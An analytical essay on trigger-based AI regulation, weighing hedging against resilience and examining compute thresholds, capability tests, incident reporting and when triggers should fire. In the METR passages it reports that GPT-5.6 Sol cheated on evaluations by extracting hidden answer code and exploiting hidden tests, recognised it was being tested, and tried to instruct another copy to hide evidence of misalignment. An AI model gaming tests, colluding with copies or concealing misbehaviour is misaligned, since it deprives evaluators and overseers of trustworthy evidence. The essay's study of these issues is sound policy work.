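# Adaptive and trigger-based AI regulation as a compromise between hedging and resilience

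## The dispute over preparing for AI, and how a trigger-based rule works

Trigger-based regulation is a way of governing a technology whose course nobody can forecast well. Lawmakers keep current duties light and specify in advance a condition, the trigger, that will bring stricter duties into force. For instance, they might leave AI companies mostly free until a model passes a specified test of skill at breaking into computer networks, then require its developer to keep that model under guard. Trigger-based regulation is one form of adaptive regulation, which also includes rules that expire unless a legislature renews them and rules that a regulator must re-examine on a set date.

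Interest in such rules for AI comes from a disagreement about how fast AI will change the world. Some researchers expect it to do so within about a decade. They favour hedging, which means accepting burdens now, mostly limits on developers, as protection in case progress is fast and dangerous. Others expect the change to take several decades. They want few limits on developers and favour resilience, meaning society's capacity to limit, absorb and recover from harm whatever its source. The main text for hedging is *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and progress accelerates sharply, and the main text for resilience is an essay by two Princeton computer scientists. Both were published in April 2025.

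### Resilience first

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that better methods change an economy only after companies turn them into products and people reorganise their work around those products, which takes decades. Electric dynamos barely raised measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because the gains came only when factory owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor think most of the danger comes from people who use AI for purposes such as crime, repression or commercial exploitation, and that much of the defence lies outside the model, including email filters and controls on dangerous biological materials.

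Their policy advice follows from that. They sort resilience measures into four groups:

- Protecting the foundations of democracy in general, especially those that AI weakens, such as a free press and fair labour markets.
- Building the capacity that later defences will need: research on AI risks, transparency requirements for developers of high-stakes systems, technical expertise in government, international cooperation, public understanding of AI.
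- Measures that help whatever AI turns into, including early warning systems, defences against known risks, incident reporting, and legal protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers.
- Measures that help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence (an AI far beyond human ability) harder to control. Open model releases belong here, as do wide access to AI for defenders and a diversity of regulators in place of a single one.

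Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three groups "no regret" policies. They also recommend the fourth, cautiously and for now, and add that policymakers should become better prepared to change course if the trajectory of AI changes. In giving that advice, they concede that some evidence would justify a different policy, but they do not specify which evidence or who would judge it.

They reject nonproliferation, which is policy that limits how many actors can obtain powerful AI. Examples include export controls, licences to build models, and bans on open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the weights) anyone can download. They argue that enforcement would have to become more and more draconian, because the knowledge is already widespread and training costs keep falling. They also think such policies do harm when they succeed. If thousands of applications run on the same few models, one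 flaw exposes all of them, much as computer worms once spread widely because most computers ran Windows. A defence that assumes nobody else has the weights fails when somebody leaks them. Restriction also concentrates the market, which is one of the harms they fear most.

Another objection is that requiring a licence to develop a model restricts people's freedom, while paying for better defences does not. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal state should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject", and they put forecasts of runaway AI in that category. In their experience, many of the scholars who fought California's AI safety bill in 2024 did so for this reason, unlike the companies that had money at stake.

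### The argument from unequal errors

The AI Futures Project, the small organisation behind the AI 2027 forecast, answered in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years. It argues that slow adoption by hospitals and courts would then matter little, because the adopters that count are AI laboratories, governments and armed forces, and none of these is waiting for decades of proof.

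The AI Futures Project writers also make a more general point about how to act before the facts are in. They cite the economist Tyler Cowen, who in March 2020 described two schools of thought about the new coronavirus. "Growthers" extrapolated the curve from Wuhan and expected a pandemic. "Base-raters" replied that very bad scenarios rarely happen and that the extrapolation relied on unproven assumptions. In hindsight, the writers say, governments should have acted on their best guess instead of waiting for a certainty that might come too late. They acknowledge the objection that they picked a scare that came true and passed over ones that came to nothing, like the panic about Halley's Comet in 1910. They reply that they ask only for ordinary judgement under uncertainty, and that deep uncertainty is no reason to act as though one were safe. They fear that with AI there may be "exactly one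 chance to handle the biggest risk of all".

Advocates of preparation rely on an argument about unequal errors, though they imply it more than they state it. Preparing for a danger that never comes wastes money and perhaps delays some useful products, while failing to prepare for one that does come may leave no way to repair the damage. If the two mistakes really differ that much, preparation makes sense even if the danger is fairly unlikely.

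This argument works well for spending on laboratories, inspectors and vaccines, but less well for restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor dispute the premise that needless restriction does only modest harm. They think it is uncertain whether such policies help or harm, and by how much, and that nonproliferation may make catastrophe more likely. History gives them some support, since the harm from over-regulation can be enormous even if it is bounded. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, who do not oppose regulation, write in *Radical Optionality* (2026) that the over-regulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths from air pollution that cleaner energy would have prevented.

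The AI Futures Project partly answers the concern about concentration of power. It says it does not want to ban open-source AI while leaving corporations alone, and that most real proposals would bind large companies or rely on treaties between states, which would restrain the powerful along with everyone else. This seems right for a slowdown that binds the leading companies, but less convincing for a licence that only they can afford.

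In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, which describes what hedging at full strength might look like. Its "Plan A" is a recommendation in the form of a story, in which the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the aim is for the two countries to agree on a "verified slowdown". Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the text, explains how the plan would work in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Each country lets the other's inspectors into its data centres. Both raise a common ceiling on AI capability at the same rate, and in the mid-2030s they hold it at roughly the level of the best human minds while researchers work on making AI safe. Alexander also discusses at length the dangers of going too slowly. The agreement may fall apart, as arms-control treaties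 have, and a government that had hidden 1.5% of its chips would in time build something dangerous with them.

All of that assumes AI progress will be fast enough to need slowing. Alexander says that if AI instead brings only a few clever innovations in the 2040s, he was wrong about everything and "none of this really matters". One commenter on Astral Codex Ten objected that the slowdown would then have delayed those innovations for no reason. Another thought the plan could probably adapt, but regretted that it included no attempt to describe how it would change with the observed rate of progress. A reviewer on the forum LessWrong writes in *plan a by ai 2040* that the pace ought to respond to evidence about how hard it is to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. But this is the reviewer's interpretation, and it concerns the difficulty of safety, so it provides no rule for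 withdrawing inspectors if AI progress stalls.

A sceptic in the same comment thread wrote that he would not mind a ceiling on capability, because he doubts that AI will ever reach it, but that a steady drag on growth would leave him worse off however AI develops. A ceiling that would restrict AI only if it became as capable as the hedgers fear is close to a conditional rule, although the inspections would cost money from the first day.

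### Common ground, and capacity before rules

In November 2025 the two camps published a joint essay in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which showed that they agree on more than their readers supposed. Both accept that AI will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as the best humans, but faster and more cheaply. Both also accept that it will no longer do so after that. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that if anyone builds and deploys strong AGI within the decade, their framework will have failed or stopped being useful.

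They also agree on a fair amount of policy. They think developers of the most advanced models should have to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors should examine those models during and at the end of training, and governments need technical staff who can follow what the industry is doing. All of them think a rapid, secret jump in capability would be dangerous, perhaps catastrophic, so governments should watch for one and the public should learn quickly about capabilities and safety incidents. The essay ends by calling for metrics that would distinguish the two futures before either arrives, and its authors said they were working on some.

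None of them proposes a trigger, but they have done what is hardest to get opponents to do, by naming an outcome that would prove one side wrong and endorsing many of the measures needed to detect it.

Winter and Bullock argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation of AI for now and spend almost without limit on the ability to regulate it well later. They assume that transformative AI, comparable in effect to the industrial revolution, is a real possibility within ten years, and that nobody knows what it will be able to do or how best to govern it. They also assume that a technology with such military uses will end up under some government oversight whatever anyone prefers, and that the institutions to provide that oversight take years to build. They want governments to protect whistleblowers, fund state testing of models, help companies secure their weights against theft, hire experts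 before anyone needs them, and require companies to report to government on their most capable models.

They insist that this costs developers next to nothing, and they make a good case for the reporting part. The Biden administration proposed a rule under which about five companies would have had to send the US Commerce Department one email every few months, and the companies did not object to the idea. The proposal still lapsed after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it, so low cost and industry acceptance do not guarantee that capacity will survive a change of government.

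Winter and Bullock approve of conditional rules as one way to keep regulation flexible, but their strategy does not depend on such rules. They want a government that can act when it becomes clear that it must, and they leave open what would make it clear. A trigger-based rule settles that question in advance, which is a stronger commitment and requires more of the people who have to agree to it.

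### A bargain between people who disagree on the forecast

Suppose a hedger puts the chance of dangerously fast progress at 60% and a sceptic puts it at 2%. They will never agree on a licensing law that starts tomorrow, because the sceptic is 98% sure it would be a burden with no benefit. But suppose the law takes effect only after some event X that both would take as a sign of the danger. The hedger gets protection in the case that worries her. The sceptic expects the law never to take effect, and if it does, it will be in circumstances where he too would want it. They need only agree that the law would be worth having if X happened, even if they disagree about how likely X is.

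A conditional rule is useful in this dispute because the two sides do not have to agree on how probable the risks are. Narayanan and Kapoor think such probabilities have no foundation, because there is no class of similar past events to count and no precise model to compute from, and they point out that estimates differ by orders of magnitude. The rule also softens the objection from liberty, since a reasonable person would find it harder to reject a restriction based on something observable than one based on a prediction.

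The sceptic in the Astral Codex Ten comments offered this bargain unprompted. He promised to support some level of international agreement if AI pushed annual economic growth above 10%, put more than 20% of workers out of a job, or posed a proven security threat far beyond anything seen so far, such as designing a bioweapon in a laboratory. He added that people who believe in fast progress should be happy with this, because they think at least one of these will happen. Another reader advised him to decide on a threshold for cyberattacks, so that he would notice when events passed it. This is one anonymous comment, but it shows both the bargain's appeal and its weakness. His economic measures would probably change only well after the AI systems responsible existed, and his security condition had no specific threshold.

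Agreeing on X is hard. Benchmark scores cannot serve as the shared signal, because Narayanan and Kapoor put little weight on them. They say GPT-4's reported place among the top tenth of bar-exam candidates is very little evidence of whether it can practise law. In the joint essay, both camps thought it possible that AI would match or beat experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, but Narayanan and Kapoor did not regard that as a sign that they were wrong.

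Narayanan and Kapoor raise a deeper objection, that compromise itself is "unlikely to work". Some measures, like transparency, help in any future and need no compromise. The contested ones help if AI remains a normal technology and do damage if it becomes superintelligent, or the reverse. Nonproliferation might contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate the market for a normal technology. Open-source AI spreads power if the technology is normal, but it might let a superintelligence loose.

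This objection is correct about a policy halfway between the two approaches. A half-strength licensing regime would still shut out small competitors and still let dangerous copies escape. But a conditional rule keeps one policy in place while the evidence is consistent with AI being a normal technology, and switches to another if the evidence changes, so each policy applies in the conditions where it does good. Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice about changing course takes this form. They also mention with approval the "circuit breakers" that followed the stock-market crash of May 2010. A circuit breaker is a trigger, since it halts trading when prices have fallen by a preset amount.

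A trigger-based rule works only if the measure held in reserve can still do its job when it starts late. Reporting duties, audits, and limits on who may buy access to a model hosted on its developer's servers can all start late. But a developer cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them. Thousands of people may have copies, and a restriction triggered the following month would affect only later releases. Theft has the same effect. Winter and Bullock observe that a company with secure weights can delay a release when a model shows alarming abilities, but that if a foreign power already has the weights, those abilities are "already … theirs to do with as they please".

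This is a problem for the advice to promote open releases for now and stay ready to change course. A government can reverse its competition policy or merge separate regulators, slowly and at some expense, but it cannot reverse a release. The number of people who hold powerful models also affects how well any later response would work. The AI Futures Project draws a comparison with finance, where a state that wants to tighten sanctions on a terrorist group quickly would rather deal with a few large banks than with thousands of cryptocurrencies.

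A trigger-based rule therefore has to apply its condition before an irreversible act, such as publishing a model's weights. A developer would test the model and publish the weights only if the result fell below the threshold. This restriction would apply from the start, so advocates of triggers should admit that it is a small hedge rather than pure waiting. It need not be burdensome while open-weight models trail the most capable closed ones. Developers also have to protect weights from theft in advance, because no later rule can make up for failing to do so.

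Regulation can also be hard to reverse, and Winter and Bullock warn that people underestimate this. A trigger that fires without real danger could create a licensing system that the licensed companies then defend for years. This would lead to the concentration that Narayanan and Kapoor worry about, though by a different route.

### The parts of a trigger

The trigger-based design predates the dispute over AI. Warren Walker, Adnan Rahman and Jonathan Cave set it out in *Adaptive Policies, Policy Analysis, and Policy-Making* (2001), a paper about planning under deep uncertainty. They advised policymakers to adopt a basic policy they could start at once, work out in advance how it might fail, and choose "signposts" to monitor, with critical values at which they would adjust the policy or reconsider it.

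A complete trigger for AI has six parts. The example in the table is an invented law on models that can attack computer networks.

| Part | What it settles | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | What to watch | How many of 50 network break-in tasks a model completes without human help |
| Threshold | The value at which the trigger fires | 25 tasks |
| Assessor | Who takes the measurement | A state testing institute, which examines every leading model before release |
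| Decision | Who declares that the trigger has fired, and how fast | The regulator has 14 days to confirm or reject the result; if it stays silent, the response starts anyway |
| Response | What changes | The developer must secure the weights to a stated standard and sell access only to customers it has vetted |
| Exit | How the response ends | The duties lapse after 12 months unless the regulator shows that the danger persists |

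Public debate tends to focus on the threshold, but a well-chosen threshold can fail if the other parts of the rule are badly designed. A developer that runs its own tests, for example, has an interest in the result. The clause about silence in the decision row also matters a great deal. If it were reversed, so that nothing happened until the regulator acted, a hesitant or friendly official could keep the law from taking effect without ever having to defend a decision.

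The parts of the rule also add up to a delay. Suppose the institute needs three weeks for its tests, the regulator uses its full two weeks, and the developer takes six months to bring its security up to standard. The response lag, the time from when the model crosses the threshold to when protection takes effect, is then about seven months, or longer if the model crossed the threshold in the laboratory before anyone tested it. The model stays unreleased for the first five weeks, but the developer could sell it during the remaining six months unless the law also forbids release until the security is in place.

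A trigger differs from a scope threshold, which determines who must obey duties already in force. The scope threshold in California's SB 1047, the bill whose opponents Narayanan and Kapoor describe, would have limited the bill to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost under $6 million. Winter and Bullock conclude from this that legislatures should leave such definitions to an agency, which can update a number without a new statute. The same reasoning applies to the threshold in a trigger, as does the drawback they acknowledge, that agencies answer to voters less directly than legislatures do.

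The exit gets the least attention of the six, though it stops a false alarm from becoming permanent policy. Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen studied a version of this problem in *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation* (2010), a survey of American health, safety and environmental rules. They looked for programmes whose designers had committed in advance to re-examining a rule and had arranged to collect new evidence for the review. Collecting that evidence is easy to leave out. In the example, the regulator would have to keep testing models and tracking real attacks throughout the 12 months, or it would reach the deadline with only the result that set off the alarm.

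## What to measure and where to set the threshold

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) compares three things a rule could measure. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is the easiest to measure but the least closely connected to harm, so officials learn little from it about how dangerous a model is. A model's capabilities are harder to measure but more closely connected to harm. Ideally, a rule would measure risk itself, meaning the likelihood and severity of damage.

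Some industries set thresholds directly on risk. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Koessler and colleagues think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for this. They would use compute to pick out models for a closer look, and capability tests to decide when a developer must add safeguards. They would use risk estimates mainly to help set the capability thresholds.

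Governor Newsom asked a group of academics for advice on AI in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which resulted from that request, advises lawmakers to start with a rule's purpose and choose a metric that fits it. A rule meant to spare start-ups might count employees, a rule against misuse might use test results, and a rule about large-scale disruption might count users. The report also considers how early anyone can know the metric's value, whether people agree on how to measure it, and whether outsiders can check it. It cites New York's experience with an earlier AI rule as a warning that a rule may have little effect when companies alone decide whether it covers them.

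They advise against thresholds based on company size. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may count as small by headcount, and DeepSeek showed that a small firm can build a very influential model. A headcount rule could miss all of them and catch large companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

### Training compute

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) calls this the first living example of a compute threshold. President Trump later revoked the order. The EU's 2024 AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities" and places extra duties on its developer. Both are scope thresholds, but a trigger could use the same measurement.

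Both numbers reflect the size of the leading models at the time, rather than a point at which models become dangerous. The United States set its figure above the size of any model then known so that the government would hear about the next generation, and by July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model that large. European lawmakers wanted to cover existing leading models, such as GPT-4. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, and puts the cost of such a training run at tens of millions of euros.

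Many companies can afford to train a model that passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2024) noted that very few American companies had probably spent $100 million on a single training run, but many companies, including, he guessed, Europe's Mistral, had spent more than $10 million. He predicted that the EU would end up regulating far more models than it expected, and he seems to have been right. In April 2026, the journalist Luca Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test for EU's AI* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months.

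People who want international limits on AI disagree even more about where to set the threshold. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set a numerical cap on training compute. The lowest cap is 10^24 operations and the highest is 10^27, a thousand times more. The proposals would presumably be closer together if there were a good method for working out how much compute is safe.

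Compute has a large advantage over test results in timing. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, a developer can estimate compute before training begins, when it draws up its budget. It can test the model only after building it. A rule based on compute can therefore require better security before there is a model to steal.

Training compute predicts capability less well than it did when governments set their thresholds. Better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations. Through distillation, developers train a small model to imitate a large one and keep much of its ability with a fraction of the compute. Developers can also get better results by using more compute at inference, when the model runs, so that it can reason longer or attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites an estimate that developers use about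 four times as much compute on running models as on training them, and predicts that inference's share will rise.

*Beyond Training* (2026) suggests that a capability which needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10^24 in one that samples and reasons at length. These figures are illustrative, and the true saving must vary by task, but a hundredfold saving would take a model from the American threshold to well below the European one. Neither rule counts compute used at inference. The paper adds, citing Pistillo and Villalobos, that a developer can stay under a threshold by fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, or expanding a model it already has.

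Modified models are another problem. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes responsible for the result only if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. This protects thousands of harmless adaptations, but someone could also add a worrying skill with a small amount of extra training and take on no new duties. For example, *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* notes that training a model to use inference well can take very little compute.

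Regulators also cannot easily check the figures they receive. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), neither the European nor the American regime set up an independent technical way to confirm that a reported number is accurate or that a developer has disclosed all its training runs.

As a compute threshold ages, it can catch a growing number of ordinary models, because training gets cheaper, and miss capable models that needed little compute. Raising the threshold fixes the first problem but makes the second worse. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, July 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted the EU to raise its threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. The European Commission acknowledges that it must adjust the threshold when technology requires it, and it can do so without a new law. By April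 2026 it had still not committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi.

Under the EU's rules, a developer above the threshold can argue that its model lacks the capabilities of the most advanced ones, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, including after an alert from a scientific panel. This makes 10^25 a starting presumption, which is about as much as compute can support. Bommasani and colleagues likewise conclude that if lawmakers use compute at all, it may work best as an easily applied first filter. They add that a law should let officials replace the metric itself as well as update the number.

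### Tests of dangerous capabilities

Capability tests measure more directly whether a model can do something harmful. Companies, state institutes and outside groups all run such tests. Deciding which capabilities to test for is harder.

Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposes criteria for choosing them. A tripwire is his word for a capability serious enough to require strong and possibly costly safeguards. Karnofsky discloses that he is married to the president of Anthropic and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He asks five things of a good tripwire:

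- It belongs to a plausible account of how harm would come about.
- Reducing the risk could take difficult safeguards. If a cheap measure would do, developers should simply adopt it now.
- Without safeguards there is a real chance of more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion.
- The description is specific enough to guide the design of a demanding test.
- The capability might appear fairly soon.

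The second criterion is easy to overlook, but it helps in designing triggers because it reserves conditional rules for measures expensive enough to be worth postponing.

Karnofsky lists six candidate capabilities. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: a model that could guide a non-expert through making one, and a model that could bring a modest state programme up to the level of a top team. Two concern cyberattacks: a model that could raise a state's general ability to carry them out, and a model that could find software flaws much faster. The other two are much cheaper mass persuasion and the automation of AI research. He calls the list a starting point and says the case for very high damage is probably weaker for cyberattacks than for some of the others.

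Karnofsky's most useful idea is the "limit eval", the hardest test that anyone could in principle run and base a decision on. For biological weapons, testers might ask people without relevant expertise to do laboratory work as hard as making a weapon, but with a harmless organism, and compare those who had the model's help with those who did not. The Nth Country Experiment is a precedent. In it, an American weapons laboratory asked physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without classified information. A model that passes a limit eval might still be harmless in practice, but no harder test would be available to show it, so Karnofsky thinks one should then assume a strong possibility of danger and act on it.

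Most tests are much easier than the dangerous tasks they are meant to warn about. A model that cannot answer written questions about pathogens will not guide anyone through a laboratory, so a low score is reassuring. But a high score proves little, since answering questions is far from making a weapon, so easy tests become less informative as models improve. Once leading models score close to the maximum, a test is saturated and can no longer distinguish a somewhat better model from a much better one. Every leading model will have crossed a threshold set on a saturated test, so the rule it triggers is in effect permanent.

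Scores can also be too low because the testers did not draw out the model's full abilities. They may have given it poor tools, too few attempts or a version that refuses dangerous requests, all limitations that a determined attacker would get around. Karnofsky says a test has to come as close as possible to what the model could do if someone used it effectively, and that this takes skilled people making a serious effort. The growth of inference makes testing harder, because the same model may fail a task on a small computing budget and pass on a large one. If a trigger specifies a score but no budget, the assessor can in effect decide whether it fires by choosing the budget.

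Models may also recognise that they are being tested. When METR (2026), a non-profit research group that evaluates AI models, examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model showed substantial awareness of its situation and reasoning about the test environment. If a model can tell a test from real use, its behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, which METR found reassuring about OpenAI's ability to detect worse tendencies. METR could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR may well be right, but this makes observed misbehaviour a very awkward indicator, because a fall in the count could mean that the model is safer or that it hides misbehaviour better. METR says testing before release cannot determine which. That would require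 deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### Time horizons and the case of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR is best known for measuring time horizons. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes how METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, and records how often the model completes each one. METR then estimates the model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) cautions that the time horizon does not show how long the model can keep running.

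A time horizon is an attractive indicator because it puts old and new models on the same scale, in units a legislator can understand. But it is only loosely linked to danger, since a model that can complete a two-day programming task is not necessarily able to cause any particular harm. It also cannot measure horizons longer than the longest tasks in the test.

The estimate of Sol's time horizon depends almost entirely on how one scores the attempts in which it cheated. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. On its standard setup, it detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In another, it built exploits into its intermediate submissions to uncover a hidden set of tests. The last column of the table applies a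 hypothetical rule that triggers when a model's 50% time horizon exceeds 24 hours.

| How the scorer treats cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | Rule set at 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Stays silent |
| Discards the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Fires |
| Counts it as success | Over 270 hours | None given | Fires |

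So whether the same model, tested on the same tasks, triggered the law would have depended on a scoring convention that few legislators would think to specify. Each convention has some justification. Counting cheating as failure makes sense because cheating does not solve the task. Counting it as success also makes sense, because finding and exploiting a flaw in the test takes skill, and if the law is about breaking into computers, that skill is quite close to the one that matters. Discarding the attempts seems neutral, but it left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

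The standard method also creates a bad incentive. It counts cheating as failure, so a model that cheats more gets a lower time horizon and is less likely to trigger the rule. A developer could benefit from this without intending to.

The intervals matter as much as the estimates. Both of those METR published for Sol include 24 hours, so neither shows whether Sol crossed the threshold. They are also wide. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated 162 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350. The top of that range is less than five times the bottom, while for Sol the ratio is eight under the standard method and almost 900 if one discards the cheating. METR had already warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. A 24-hour threshold would therefore lie beyond what the test can reliably measure, a mistake a legislature could easily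 make by picking a number because it seemed comfortably far off.

METR did not regard any of its three numbers as a robust measurement. It still judged, from other scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research and would not enable fully automated AI research. If that is correct, a rule that fired on the 71-hour reading might well have raised a false alarm. But METR relied on expert judgement, which a rule tied to one number would have excluded, and partly on information from the developer.

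A statute could fix the scoring method in advance, set the threshold well within the range of the test, and specify what happens when the measurement fails. If a failed measurement has no consequences, the rule is weakest for the models that are hardest to test. The statute could, for example, require further tests within a short deadline after an unreliable result, with safeguards on the model in the meantime.

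### AI research done by AI

Many people who expect fast progress worry most about AI that can do AI research. Karnofsky would set the tripwire for this at AI that can do all the work of a top company's main research teams for a similar total cost, or that makes progress dramatically faster than it was from 2022 to 2024. He notes that these teams probably have no more than a few hundred people each, and that AI able to replace them could be like adding hundreds of thousands more people. He also sees this capability as an early sign of skill at research in general, because AI companies are working hard on it and can test their results quickly.

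Nobody has an accepted way to measure how well a model can do research. Testers can give a model research tasks, but it may take months to find out whether real research was any good. Looking for acceleration in AI capabilities avoids this problem, but an acceleration will have been going on for a while before it is clear in the data.

Companies publish a third kind of figure, the share of work that AI does for them. Kwon and Casper (2026) report in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI generated about 90% of the company's internal code. Anthropic later said in its June 2026 post *When AI builds itself* that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged in May. The two figures probably differ because they count different things, not because AI was doing less of the work by then, and that is a problem for anyone who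 wants to write a threshold such as "85% of code" into law.

The share of code written by AI is also a poor guide to the share of research done by AI. A company could have AI write nearly all its code while people choose every experiment and interpret every result. The decisive change would come when AI took over that work, but the code figure might hardly move then because it would already be close to 100%.

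When a company releases a model, users, researchers and journalists report on what it does. Kwon and Casper point out that a model used only internally produces no such signals. Regulators cannot work out for themselves which internal systems exist or what those systems can do. Companies may also keep retraining internal models and connecting them to other systems without any clear release date, so a single test can soon be out of date. The indicator that probably matters most under fast progress therefore depends most on developers' own reports.

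### Real incidents

Actual harm is more convincing evidence than any test result, but it arrives last, so it is no use to trigger rules meant to prevent a catastrophe. It works better for dangers that begin with smaller events, such as fraud or attacks on computer networks.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend a reporting system for such events. Its main advantage is that regulators can learn about harms without predicting them, whereas a capability test reveals only what somebody thought to test for. They suggest defining reportable events narrowly at first, because systems in other fields have collected so many reports that the important ones got lost. Reporting would be mandatory for developers and voluntary for users. The system would also need people to read the reports, which can be expensive. The American cybersecurity agency's mandatory reporting programme is estimated to cost billions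 of dollars over ten years.

Some studies suggest that many people do not report bad reactions to vaccines, even where the law requires it. Bommasani and colleagues think reporting may work better when the people reporting share an interest in reducing the risk or have some protection from punishment. In aviation, for example, NASA collects confidential safety reports for the regulator.

Linking incident reports to a regulatory trigger would discourage honest reporting. If a tenth serious incident brought in a licensing law, the company that knew about the tenth would have a strong reason not to classify it as serious. Confidential reports might avoid this, but they are a weak legal basis for imposing duties. A simple count also rises when more people use AI or when reporting improves, even if the technology is no more dangerous. A trigger based on the severity of a single event, investigated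 by an outside body, would be harder to manipulate and less sensitive to the number of users.

Companies also see near misses before anyone is harmed. OpenAI shared some with METR, including attempts by Sol to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment (pursuing goals its developers did not intend). Such events give much earlier warning than public incidents, but again only if the company discloses them.

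### When the trigger should fire

None of these indicators gives certainty, so lawmakers have to decide how much doubt to accept. A simple calculation helps. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, given the latest reading. Let F be the cost of a false alarm, and M the extra cost of a missed one compared with acting in time. If the rule fires, the expected cost is (1 − p) × F, because firing is a mistake only when there is no danger. If it stays silent, the expected cost is p × M. Firing is the better choice when

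p × M > (1 − p) × F, which is the same as p > F / (F + M).

If a missed alarm and a false alarm are equally bad, the rule should trigger once danger is more likely than not. If a missed alarm is 20 times as bad as a false one, the rule should trigger once the probability of danger passes 1/21, or about 5%. The threshold falls to about 1% if a missed alarm is 100 times as bad, and to about 0.1% if it is 1,000 times as bad.

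To turn this into a threshold, somebody has to estimate how p changes with the indicator. Suppose a law requires testing models on 50 network break-in tasks, and experts think the danger is 5% likely for a model that completes 12 tasks and 50% likely for one that completes 25. A legislature that considered the two mistakes equally bad would set the threshold at 25, and one that considered a missed alarm 20 times worse would set it at 12.

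The same reasoning changes what to do about Sol. Suppose for simplicity that a model is dangerous when its time horizon is above 24 hours. If we roughly approximate METR's interval of 5 to 40 hours as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 16% chance that Sol was above 24 hours. With M at 20 times F, a rule based on probability would trigger even on the strictest scoring, although the central estimate is less than half the threshold.

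This is a problem for the compromise between hedgers and sceptics, because the worse a missed alarm is relative to a false one, the earlier the trigger fires and the closer the regime comes to plain hedging. Someone who thinks a missed alarm is a thousand times worse than a false one, and who already puts the danger at 1%, should want the strict rules today. People who prepare because the errors are unequal therefore also have a reason not to wait for a trigger.

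If the hedger at 60% and the sceptic at 2% both accept that M is 20 times F, both should act once the probability of danger exceeds about 5%. The sceptic will cross that threshold after a reading that is about two and a half times as likely if the danger is real as if it is not, which is fairly weak evidence. The hedger is already well above 5%, so she can accept waiting only if the absence of an alarm would bring her down to that level. That requires a test that misses no more than about one real danger in thirty. It is hard to believe that any current test is that good, given what happened with Sol. On these numbers, the hedger has better reason than the sceptic to refuse a trigger rule, although advocates of triggers usually have to persuade sceptics.

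Early triggers also produce frequent false alarms. A rule that fires when the danger is just under 5% likely will be wrong about 20 times out of 21 in such cases. Under the calculation, firing is still the better choice, and it may be right to accept the false alarms, as people accept smoke detectors that go off because of burnt toast. But each false alarm gives companies and voters a reason to ignore or repeal the rule, and the formula leaves this out because it treats F as fixed.

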